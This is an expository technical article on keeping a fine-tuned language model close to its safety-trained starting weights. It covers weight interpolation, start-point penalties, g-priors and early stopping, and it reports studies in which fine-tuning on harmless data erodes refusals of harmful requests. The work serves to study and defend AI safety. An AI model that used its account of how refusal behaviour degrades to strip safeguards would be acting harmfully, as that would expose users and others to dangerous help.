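# Safety alignment as a prior in fine-tuning: weight interpolation, regularization and shrinkage

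## Fine-tuning an aligned model, and what it means to call safety a prior

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write an answer to a prompt, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training includes safety training, in which developers show the model examples of suitable answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it refuses requests for help with building a bomb or committing fraud. The resulting model is the *aligned model*, and θ0 stands for its weights, written as one long list of numbers. Here, "aligned" means that the model has been through this training, however well it worked.

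Many users then adapt the aligned model to a job of their own, such as answering medical questions. In *downstream fine-tuning* they continue the training on pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y, adjusting the weights θ to lower the task loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where p_θ(y | x) is the model's probability for the target answer and the sum runs over the training pairs. Training starts at θ0 and ends at new weights, θ_ft. Nothing in L(θ) rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

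Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation, which needs less. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product BA of two thin matrices. If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the product has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original's 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so training begins exactly at the aligned model.

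### The problem

Researchers test whether safety training has survived fine-tuning by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and measuring the share it complies with. This share is called the *attack success rate* (ASR), although the "attack" is often just a plain question.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines how aligned models respond to harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta with 8 billion weights, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it starts laying out a plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses. Neither dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable.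 Of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models, all trained on harmless data, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points above their starting model's. For the Llama model, the rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on three instruction-style datasets, but stayed below 1.5% after training on mathematics or medical exam questions.

Other groups report the same kind of loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found it whether the fine-tuning data was harmful or harmless (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples (*When Safety Routing Breaks*).

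The percentages depend on how answers are counted, so figures from different papers are not exactly comparable. Some researchers count any answer that does not start with a stock refusal phrase, while others ask a second language model to judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report that some of their models, after training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, replied to safety questions with a single letter or word, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. They also found that harmfulness often rose early in training and later fell, ending near its starting level in both of their 8-billion-weight models. The loss of safety is therefore common but not inevitable. Bad judging does not fully explain it either, since Cao and colleagues labelled incoherent text separately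 and left it out of their compliance rate.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, state the user's goal as a constrained problem, which is to minimize the task loss while the loss on a set of safety examples rises by no more than a tolerance ε. This requires safety examples, but developers rarely release the ones they used. A user who has only θ0 therefore needs a substitute for the safety condition. The simplest is to stay close to θ0, and Bayesian statistics gives one way to make that precise.

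### From a prior to a penalty

In a toy model, a single weight can be either 0, its value in the aligned model, or 1, which suits the new task better. The *prior* is the probability of each value before seeing any task data, say 0.9 for the aligned value and 0.1 for the new one. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed task data under each value, say 0.2 if the weight is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, giving 0.18 and 0.06, then rescales these products to sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, which is 0.75 for the aligned value and 0.25 for the new one. The data favour the new value three to one, but the aligned value is still more probable because the prior favoured it nine to one.

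Real weights vary continuously, so the prior has to be a density. The usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the aligned model:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ0‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖θ − θ0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, and σ is the width of the bell. The inverse variance 1/σ² is the *prior precision*. Bayes' rule now says that the posterior is proportional to p(D | θ) × p(θ), where D is the task data. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns the product into a sum:

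−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) + ‖θ − θ0‖² / 2σ² + constant.

The first term on the right is the task loss L(θ). The weights with the highest posterior probability are therefore the ones that minimize

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖², with λ = 1/σ².

A Gaussian prior centred on θ0 is equivalent to a squared-distance penalty toward θ0 when the aim is to find the peak of the posterior rather than its whole shape. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended this penalty for image networks under the name L2-SP, for "starting point", and noted the Bayesian reading. They also connected it to the older statistical tradition of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from its best fit toward a chosen point. Training code often averages the loss over the n training examples, whereas the formula sums it. The matching penalty strength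 is then 1/(nσ²), where σ² is the prior variance, so a user who collects ten times as much data but keeps the same penalty setting unintentionally cuts the prior variance to a tenth.

### A centre without a width

The toy model shows how strongly the fine-tuned weight depends on the prior's width, σ. Let the weight take any value, with the aligned value still at 0 and a task loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The penalized solution is then σ²/(1 + σ²). With the same centre and data, widths of 1/3, 1 and 3 give weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the model stopped refusing once the weight passed about 0.4, only the narrowest of these priors would preserve its safety.

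The released model's weights give fine-tuning the centre of a prior but not its width, because they come without error bars. A fully Bayesian treatment would use the posterior from safety training as the prior for the new task, and its spread would show how far each weight can move before safety suffers. Estimating that spread normally takes safety data, which the user lacks. In practice people try several regularization strengths, each of which sets a width for the prior, and keep the best. Li and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, testing each candidate on held-out examples, and the chosen value differed between experiments. This is sensible when accuracy on the new task is the only goal, but it is a weakness for safety, because the width is chosen without measuring refusals.

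### Three things "safety prior" can mean

In the strictest sense, the prior is the bell-shaped probability distribution over weights just derived, centred on θ0. If it has the same width in every direction, it implies that changes of a given size are equally probable whichever weights they affect, which is doubtful. Kim and colleagues have evidence that direction matters. They froze a share of the safety-relevant weights in a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the rest. Average ASR over four kinds of attack fell from 54% with nothing frozen to 34% with a tenth of the weights frozen and 18% with half. Freezing a tenth after rotating the weights into coordinates derived from safety examples brought it to 15%. In a separate test on the chat version of the model, where they chose the frozen weights by their importance for safety, the rotation made less difference (9.2% without it, 6.9%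 with it).

A prior can also be a distribution over *outputs*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed training that rewards good answers while penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π0. They showed that the ideal result is a posterior,

π(answer) ∝ π0(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β),

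with π0 as the prior, the reward r as the evidence and β setting how much the prior counts. Suppose π0 refuses a harmful request with probability 99% and complies with probability 1%. The reward would have to favour compliance by about 4.6β to bring the odds to even. If it favours neither answer, the probabilities stay at 99 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning offers no such protection, since the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, including prompts that the training data never touch.

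In Korbak and colleagues' setting, π0 is the *pretrained* model, and good behaviour comes in through the reward. Safety becomes the prior only one stage later, when the aligned model serves as π0. Choosing the strength β then raises the same difficulty as choosing σ, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on such settings. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that, under harmful fine-tuning, a weak KL constraint failed to preserve safety and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task.

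In its loosest use, "safety prior" covers any method that keeps the fine-tuned model near the aligned one, for instance by freezing certain neurons or by projecting weight updates onto directions that the designers consider safe. Such a method need not involve a probability distribution, and without one the word "prior" helps readers picture the method more than predict its results. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that keeping weight changes small is not enough, because a layer's output can change when either its weights or its input changes, and a limit on the weights addresses only the first cause. This is right for a single layer but too strong for the whole network. With the prompt fixed, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a limit on all the weights restricts the inputs too. They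 are still right to warn that later layers can amplify a small early change, so a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

A Bayesian method can also get its safety from a source other than θ0. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) computes a posterior from both the fine-tuning data and a separate safety dataset, so safety enters as evidence.

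### Weight interpolation

*Weight interpolation* leaves the training alone. The user fine-tunes as usual and afterwards takes a point on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(α) = θ0 + α(θ_ft − θ0) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ_ft.

The interpolation coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. At 0 the result is the aligned model, at 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and at 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two. With LoRA, the difference θ_ft − θ0 is the trained addition BA, so interpolating means multiplying BA by α.

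The method came from image classification. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) called it WiSE-FT and tested it on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five related test sets, with images such as sketches and odd viewpoints, from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the two models' weights equally gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other five, better than either model alone. They recommended α = 0.5 when nothing more is known about the problem. This success was not obvious in advance, because averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points gives accuracy no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that networks which share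 part of their training often have a path of low error between them, but they leave the full explanation open.

They tested only images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to mathematical reasoning. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) used it to recover safety, averaging an aligned model with its fine-tuned version without using safety data. They too chose α, which sets how much of the aligned model remains, by performance on the task's validation data rather than by safety.

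Interpolation and the squared penalty look like close relatives. In the one-weight example, a prior of width 1 and an average with α = 0.5 land on the same value. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a more general link by rearranging a single training step under the penalty. With learning rate η, and the same penalty on every weight, the step is

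θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ0 − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the task loss. The first two terms are an average of the current weights and the old ones. The penalty thus averages a little at every step, whereas interpolation averages once, at the end. With billions of weights and a curved loss, the two procedures may finish in different places. Wortsman and colleagues tried the squared penalty as an alternative for CLIP, and no strength they tested matched the best trade-off that interpolation achieved. Does interpolation nonetheless amount to regularized fine-tuning, and if so, under what conditions, and does that account predict when safety survives?

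## Theory: when averaging weights equals a penalty toward the aligned model

Averaging the aligned and fine-tuned weights can be exactly equivalent to fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the aligned model. If the task loss is quadratic, the equivalent penalty on movement in each direction is proportional to the curvature of the task loss in that direction, so it usually differs from the plain squared distance. A user who averages weights therefore adopts a particular prior, probably without intending to.

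### The derivation

Suppose that the task loss is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights:

L(θ) = L(θ_ft) + ½(θ − θ_ft)ᵀ H (θ − θ_ft).

The matrix H describes the *curvature* of the loss, or how fast it rises as the weights move away from θ_ft. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the loss rises independently, and each usually mixes many weights. Moving a distance x along a direction of curvature h adds ½hx² to the loss. The direction is sharp if h is large and flat if h is small.

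A general Gaussian prior centred on θ0 has a precision matrix Λ in place of the single number 1/σ², so it can resist movement more in some directions than in others. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is then

½(θ − θ_ft)ᵀ H (θ − θ_ft) + ½(θ − θ0)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ0).

Let d = θ_ft − θ0 be the displacement that fine-tuning produced, and u = θ − θ0 the movement away from the aligned model in the final answer. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so H(u − d) + Λu = 0. Collecting the terms in u gives (H + Λ)u = Hd, and therefore

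θ = θ0 + (H + Λ)⁻¹ H (θ_ft − θ0).

This posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Interpolation, by contrast, sets u = αd. The two agree for every possible displacement only if (H + Λ)⁻¹H is α times the identity matrix. Multiplying through by H + Λ turns this condition into H = α(H + Λ), or

Λ = ((1 − α)/α) H.

An equal average (α = 0.5) thus corresponds to a prior that constrains the weights exactly as strongly as the task data does in every direction. With α = 0.8, the prior constrains them a quarter as strongly as the data.

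The requirement is weaker for one particular displacement d, since only Λd has to equal ((1 − α)/α)Hd. The ordinary squared-distance penalty, Λ = λI, meets it when d lies along a single eigenvector of H, or along several with the same curvature. A single weight can move along only one direction, which is why a prior of width 1 and an average with α = 0.5 gave the same value in the one-weight example.

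Large networks have many directions in which the task loss does not change at all. For a linear model, *TRACER* (2026) shows that plain fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged in directions that the task inputs do not reach, so the algebra still applies to the remaining directions.

### The prior implied by an average

Statisticians already have a name for a prior of this shape. It is Zellner's g-prior, a standard choice in linear regression, where a vector of outcomes y equals Xβ plus noise. Each row of X holds the inputs of one example, and β holds the unknown coefficients. Hans, Peruggia and Wang (2021), in *Empirical Bayes Model Averaging with Influential Observations*, give the version with a freely chosen centre. With θ0 as the centre and s² as the noise variance, the prior is a Gaussian with covariance g·s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and the posterior mean is

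(1/(1 + g)) × θ0 + (g/(1 + g)) × (the least-squares estimate).

This is weight interpolation with α = g/(1 + g). The curvature of the regression loss is H = XᵀX/s², so the prior precision is H/g, as the derivation requires. An α of 0.5 means g = 1, and an α of 0.9 means g = 9. According to *Mixtures of g-priors in Generalized Linear Models* (2015), Zellner's proposal was attractive because it required only a prior guess at the coefficients and one number, g. Someone fine-tuning a released model similarly starts with θ0 and has one number to choose.

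The g-prior can also be interpreted as imaginary data. *Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (2013) shows that a g-prior centred on zero is the posterior from a flat prior after observing imaginary outcomes on the same inputs X, with g times the usual noise variance. These outcomes carry as much weight as n/g real observations, where n is the size of the dataset. If the centre moves to θ0, the imaginary outcomes become the aligned model's predictions. For 1,000 task examples and α = 0.8, averaging is then equivalent to adding 250 examples in which the aligned model answers the task's prompts.

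This result is a concern for safety. A user who fine-tunes on school mathematics and then averages the weights in effect adopts a prior centred on θ0, which reflects safety training. But the prior's shape, which sets how far the weights may move in each direction, comes entirely from the mathematics prompts. Those prompts include no harmful requests, so the shape contains no information about safety.

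Averaging weights has an advantage over a squared-distance penalty when a network's weights can be rescaled without changing its behaviour. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) uses a rescaling that exists in many language models, which multiplies the weights of a normalization layer by arbitrary constants and divides the matching columns of the next layer by the same constants. If θ0 and θ_ft are both rescaled this way, so is their average, and its answers stay the same. But doubling the scale of a weight quadruples the squared-distance penalty for the same change in behaviour, so the result of using the penalty depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

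For a language model, the penalty implied by averaging is legitimate, but it is hard to regard as a belief anyone held beforehand, because it is determined only once fine-tuning has finished. In linear regression, H depends only on the inputs, so an analyst can fix the prior before seeing any outcomes. The curvature of a language model's loss depends on the weights where it is measured, here θ_ft, which depend on the training answers.

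Research on model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models, has justified averaging under a stricter assumption. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) explains that a plain average finds the most probable joint weights if each model's posterior is a Gaussian with equal width in all directions, but adds that real posteriors probably look quite different. The derivation above only requires the two precision matrices to be proportional. For cases where they are not, *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) averages each weight separately, counting each model's value in proportion to its *Fisher information*, a measure of how strongly a small change in that weight alters the model's output probabilities. Applied to an aligned model and its fine-tuned version, this is the posterior-mean formula with the aligned model's Fisher information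 as Λ and the fine-tuned model's as H. If the aligned model's Fisher information is computed on harmful requests and refusals, the shape of the prior does carry information about safety.

### What the ordinary penalty does

With Λ = λI, the posterior-mean formula separates into one equation per direction. Along a direction of curvature h, the penalized solution keeps a fraction

h/(h + λ)

of the movement that unpenalized fine-tuning would make. Li and colleagues derived this result for L2-SP, the start-point penalty, and described their assumptions as highly simplifying. If h is much larger than λ, the weights move almost as freely as without a penalty. If h is much smaller, they barely leave the aligned model. The start-point penalty thus gives up movement where the task gains little from it, whereas interpolation gives up the same share everywhere.

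An example with two directions shows how this can affect safety. Suppose the task has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, fine-tuning moves the weights by 1 in each, and λ = 10. The penalty keeps 100/110 = 0.909 of the movement in the sharp direction and 1/11 = 0.091 in the flat one. The task loss, measured above its minimum, is ½(100 × 0.091² + 1 × 0.909²) = 0.83. Interpolation reaches the same loss at α = 0.872, so the two methods can be compared at equal task loss.

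Suppose a safety loss is also quadratic, with its minimum at θ0 and its own curvatures in the same two directions. The table gives its value for curvatures (1, 100), where the safety loss is sharp in the direction in which the task loss is flat, and (100, 1), where both losses are sharp in the same direction.

| | Kept in the task's sharp direction | Kept in the task's flat direction | Task loss | Safety loss, curvature (1, 100) | Safety loss, curvature (100, 1) |
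|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Start-point penalty, λ = 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 41.3 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.83 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The penalty removes nearly all of the damage when safety depends on the direction that the task hardly uses, while interpolation removes about a quarter. When safety and the task depend on the same direction, both do badly, though interpolation does slightly better. No method can then achieve a lower safety loss than interpolation at the same task loss. This is because the best penalty has the same shape as the safety loss, which here is H. In the first case, a penalty with curvatures proportional to (1, 100) would reduce the safety loss to 0.42, about half the loss under the ordinary penalty. We would have to measure a real language model to know which case it resembles.

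Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a sequence of linear regression tasks. The penalty that minimizes the expected error takes its shape from the curvature of the earlier tasks, each weighted by its number of examples. They also construct a problem with two tasks, each informative mainly about one of two directions, where even the best single λ can do arbitrarily worse than a penalty with the right shape. The gap is larger than in the table partly because their data are noisy, and they measure how far the estimated coefficients are from the true ones. Their theory assumes that all the tasks share the same true coefficients, which is a strong assumption for safety because a dataset of medical answers and a dataset of refusals may not share a best set of weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge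 that learning the tasks in sequence might not work at all if the true coefficients differ a lot.

Results from image networks suggest that the centre of the prior can matter more than its shape. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four new datasets and tested them on the original one. Accuracy on the original data fell by 14 to 24 percentage points with the usual penalty toward zero, by 3.6 to 5.3 points with the start-point penalty, and by 3.2 to 4.9 points with a penalty that also used Fisher information from the original data. Adding the shape reduced the loss by only about half a point. This may understate what shape can do, because their version used one Fisher value per weight and so could not represent sharp directions that mix weights. It also required the original data, and users normally lack the original safety data.

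### Stopping early

Fine-tuning already contains some pull toward the start, because it begins at θ0 and ends after a limited number of steps. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance to θ_ft, along a direction of curvature h, by 1 − ηh at every step. After t steps it has covered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηh)^t

of the way. Like the start-point penalty, it moves far in sharp directions and little in flat ones.

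*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with the penalty. No single λ reproduces early stopping in all directions, but λ = 1/(ηt) comes close. With this λ, and steps small enough to treat training as continuous, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of the penalty. The paper also gives the penalty that matches early stopping exactly, whose strength along a direction of curvature h is h/((1 − ηh)^(−t) − 1). This strength is close to 1/(ηt) in flat directions and falls toward zero in sharp ones. Zhao and colleagues proved the same equivalence for training that starts from an earlier task's weights, as in fine-tuning.

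The factor of 1.69 applies only to the total error in estimating the task's true coefficients and does not bound the safety loss. Early stopping gives almost no protection in a direction where fine-tuning converges quickly. In the two-direction example, 20 steps of size 0.005 match λ = 10 and cover practically all of the distance in the task's sharp direction, but only 0.095 of it in the flat one. If safety is sharp in the task's flat direction, the safety loss is 0.95, about as good as with the penalty. If safety and the task are sharp in the same direction, the safety loss is 50.0 out of a possible 50.5, compared with 41.3 with the penalty.

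The resemblance is even looser in real networks. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, trained a small image network on data with 20% wrong labels. As they weakened a penalty toward zero, the test error fell, rose and fell again, reaching its lowest value in two separate ranges of penalty strength. Longer training without a penalty also made the error fall, rise and fall, but it reached its lowest value only once.

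Early stopping also qualifies the g-prior result, which assumed that θ_ft minimizes the task loss. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, note that users typically fine-tune for only two to five passes over the data. The model they average may therefore be far from the minimum in flat directions. Suppose someone stops after the same 20 steps and then interpolates with α = 0.872. The result keeps 0.872 of the full movement in the sharp direction and 0.083 in the flat one. The matching prior has precision 14.7 in the sharp direction and 11.0 in the flat one, which is close to an ordinary start-point penalty. Interpolation after brief training can therefore protect flat directions well, though most of that protection comes from stopping early.

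In a very short run, movement in every direction is proportional to the number of steps, as it is in a flat direction, so keeping half of the displacement is the same as training half as long. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) identifies a similar limit as a hidden assumption of task arithmetic, a merging method that adds scaled displacements to a starting model. Task arithmetic treats the task's curvature as zero, which should cause errors, according to the paper.

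### Averaging a path and averaging its ends

Interpolation combines only the weights from the start and end of training. Other methods average weights from intermediate steps, and some results about these methods are easy to mistake for results about interpolation.

Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, averaged the points on the training path with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step, so the earliest points count most. For linear regression starting from zero, they proved that this average converges in expectation to the solution with a penalty on squared distance from zero. Moving the origin to θ0 gives the same result for training that starts at θ0 and a penalty on squared distance from θ0.

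The calculation is short. After k steps, training has covered 1 − (1 − ηh)^k of the distance in a direction of curvature h. Give step k the weight (1 − c)c^k, starting from k = 0 at θ0, and sum over all the steps. The average then covers

1 − (1 − c)/(1 − c(1 − ηh)),

which equals h/(h + λ) if c = 1/(1 + ηλ). With η = 0.005 and λ = 10, c is about 0.952. The aligned model itself receives 4.8% of the weight, and the average step number is 20.

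This is useful in practice because one training run gives the solutions for many values of λ, as long as the points along the way are stored. Neu and Rosasco warn that the average can be noisier than the penalized solution, because a large λ puts most of the weight on a few early points. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) bounded this noise and extended the result to changing step sizes.

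Averaging the weights along the training path gives a different result from averaging its two endpoints because the path is curved. Gradient descent moves first along the sharp directions and later along the flat ones, so early points on the path have covered nearly all of the distance in the sharp directions but little of it in the flat ones. A path average can therefore keep 0.909 of the movement in a sharp direction and 0.091 in a flat one. An average of the endpoints lies on the straight line between θ0 and θ_ft, where every point keeps the same fraction in both directions.

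The two coincide if the path is straight. This happens when every step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, as in Newton's method, so that all directions advance at the same rate. Wu and colleagues proved that averaging such a path gives the solution with the penalty (λ/2)(θ − θ0)ᵀH(θ − θ0), with θ0 as the origin. This penalty corresponds to the g-prior, with α = 1/(1 + λ). Language-model training rarely uses the full curvature matrix, but its usual optimizers rescale the step for each weight, so real paths probably lie between the two cases.

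The guarantees weaken quickly outside linear regression. For other bowl-shaped losses, Wu and colleagues proved that the path average lies between two penalized solutions, but their theorem covers only penalties stronger than the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the curvature. If those bounds are 100 and 1, λ must exceed 99. In their experiments on image networks, averaging raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. However, the networks started from random weights, and the average excluded the weights from the first 60 of 300 passes over the data, which would have pulled it toward the start. The experiments are therefore little evidence about whether path averaging preserves what a model knew before fine-tuning. The running averages that some developers keep during training resemble the average in the theory even less, since they usually give the latest points the most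 weight.

### Where the quadratic picture breaks down

The analysis so far assumes that H stays the same between θ0 and θ_ft. The standard training loss violates this even in a simple case. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so successful fine-tuning reduces the curvature that the analysis treats as constant. If a model can fit every training answer perfectly, the loss may have no minimum, and further training keeps pushing the weights outward.

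The approximation is more reliable when the weights move less. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) studies when a fine-tuned model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. With a squared-error loss, a model that is linear in its weights has exactly the quadratic task loss assumed here. The paper proves that a start-point penalty keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the start however long training lasts. Without the penalty, its bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. A strong enough penalty also keeps the weights inside the region where the model is smooth enough for the analysis. However, the bound on the gap between the real and linear models still grows with time, and a very strong penalty can hurt task performance.

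A start-point penalty helps create the conditions its quadratic analysis requires. Interpolation does not, because the averaging happens only after unrestrained fine-tuning. Sun and Raskutti prove that the error of the linear approximation shrinks as a network becomes wider, which offers some reassurance for very large networks. However, their proof treats the task as regression and scales the attention layers differently from standard models, so it does not establish whether a particular 8-billion-weight model is wide enough.

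A user can test the quadratic approximation by measuring both losses along the line between the two models. If the task loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ_ft, its excess over that minimum at coefficient α is (1 − α)² times the excess at θ0. If the safety loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ0, its excess is α² times the excess at θ_ft. The model halfway along the line should therefore have three quarters of the task improvement and one quarter of the safety damage, whatever the curvatures are. Large departures from these fractions mean that H changes along the line or that a minimum lies elsewhere.

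The most serious departure is a *loss barrier*, a stretch of the line where the averaged model is worse than the two end models would suggest. For models with about equal losses, *BUMP* (2026) gives the common definition, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two end losses. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version usually have very different task losses, so the definition in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) suits them better. It compares the loss at each point with a straight line drawn between the two end losses. A quadratic bowl never rises above that straight line, so any barrier under this definition means the loss is not a quadratic bowl.

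Wang measured the loss on ordinary text along the line between the weights of pretrained models and those of versions trained further. For four pairs of pretrained and assistant models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss changed smoothly and differed by less than 0.1 nats per token between the two ends. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose weights had moved further, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats on the way from the assistant model to the pretrained one. For two models with extensive extra training on code or mathematics, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. Wang interpolated only the networks' main blocks, so a rise that continues all the way to the pretrained end may come from a mismatch with the parts left at their later values, rather than from a barrier between two working models. The pattern still fits the theory, in that interpolation was harmless when the weights had moved little and often harmful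 when they had moved far. However, these measurements concern general text, and a model could stop refusing harmful requests somewhere along the line even if its loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

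## Theory: averaging weights compared with averaging models

The penalty account treats the averaged weights as one estimate, the peak of a single posterior. *Bayesian model averaging* instead keeps several models and averages their predictions. The α in weight interpolation is not the probability that the fine-tuned model is the right one, although the name "model averaging" may suggest it.

### Bayesian model averaging

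Given candidate models M₁, …, M_K and data D, the averaged prediction is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(M_k | D) × p(y | x, M_k), with p(M_k | D) ∝ p(M_k) × p(D | M_k).

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017), this combination is optimal if the prior is correct and one of the candidate models generated the data.

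Let the aligned and fine-tuned models be the only candidates, and let w be the posterior probability of the fine-tuned one. Then

w/(1 − w) = prior odds × exp(the fine-tuned model's total advantage in log probability).

Suppose the fine-tuned model gains 0.1 nat per fresh task example, so it assigns the correct answer about 10.5% more probability than the aligned model does. The examples must be fresh because θ_ft was trained to fit the old ones. After 100 examples the advantage is 10 nats, which turns even odds into odds of about 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰) in favour of the fine-tuned model. About 138 examples are enough to cancel prior odds of a million to one in favour of the aligned model.

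Whatever the prior, w rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within 44 examples. For w to equal 0.5 after 1,000 examples, the prior odds would have to be about 10⁴³ to one, and a different prior would be needed for w to equal 0.5 after 1,100. A fixed α is therefore not a posterior model probability. The shrinkage weight from a start-point penalty of fixed strength changes far more slowly, since the amount of data must grow 81-fold to take it from 0.1 to 0.9 in a given direction. When Wortsman and colleagues retrained only CLIP's final layer, the best α rose with the amount of data. Values near the aligned end did well with one example per class, and higher values did better with up to 50 per class.

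Model averaging has a worse problem for safety because w is the same for every prompt. If all the data are school mathematics, 138 problems are enough to switch harmful requests to the fine-tuned model too, although the data contain no harmful requests. This happens because the only candidates are the aligned model and the fine-tuned model. A third model that answered mathematics like the fine-tuned model and harmful requests like the aligned one would fit the data exactly as well as the fine-tuned model. No amount of mathematics could then change the odds between those two, so the prior would determine them. But nobody has the third model's weights, and finding them is the aim of safe fine-tuning.

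When none of the candidate models matches the true process, model averaging still converges on one of them, the closest to the truth in KL divergence. Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking* instead, which uses the mixture that maximizes the log probability of held-out examples. Suppose the aligned model always gives the correct answer probability 0.5, while the fine-tuned model gives it 0.9 on 70% of prompts and 0.1 on the rest. The aligned model has the better average log probability, so if model averaging starts at even odds, 100 new examples shift them to about 1,260 to 1 in its favour. Stacking gives the two models equal weight, so the correct answer gets probability 0.7 on the first group of prompts and 0.3 on the rest, a better average log probability than either model achieves alone.

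Tuning α on validation data, as Farn and colleagues did, is closer to stacking, although stacking combines predictions rather than weights.

### When averaged weights give averaged outputs

A mixture of predictions requires running both models for every answer, whereas interpolation leaves only one to run. To see when the results agree, let f(x, θ) be the model's *logits*, the scores that it exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. With d = θ_ft − θ0, expand both averages around θ0:

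- averaged weights: f(θ0 + αd) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇fᵀd + ½α² dᵀ∇²f d
- averaged logits: (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ_ft) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇fᵀd + ½α dᵀ∇²f d

The first-order terms match, which leaves a gap of −½α(1 − α) dᵀ∇²f d. Wortsman and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if the logits are linear in the weights along the line between the two sets of weights. Otherwise, the gap grows with the square of the distance between them.

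Averaging weights and averaging outputs give different results even in a network that only multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If fine-tuning moves both weights from 1 to 1.2, the output for an input of 1 goes from 1 to 1.44. Averaging the outputs equally gives 1.22, and averaging the weights gives 1.1² = 1.21. If both weights move to 3 instead, ten times as far, the results are 5 and 4, and the gap is a hundred times larger.

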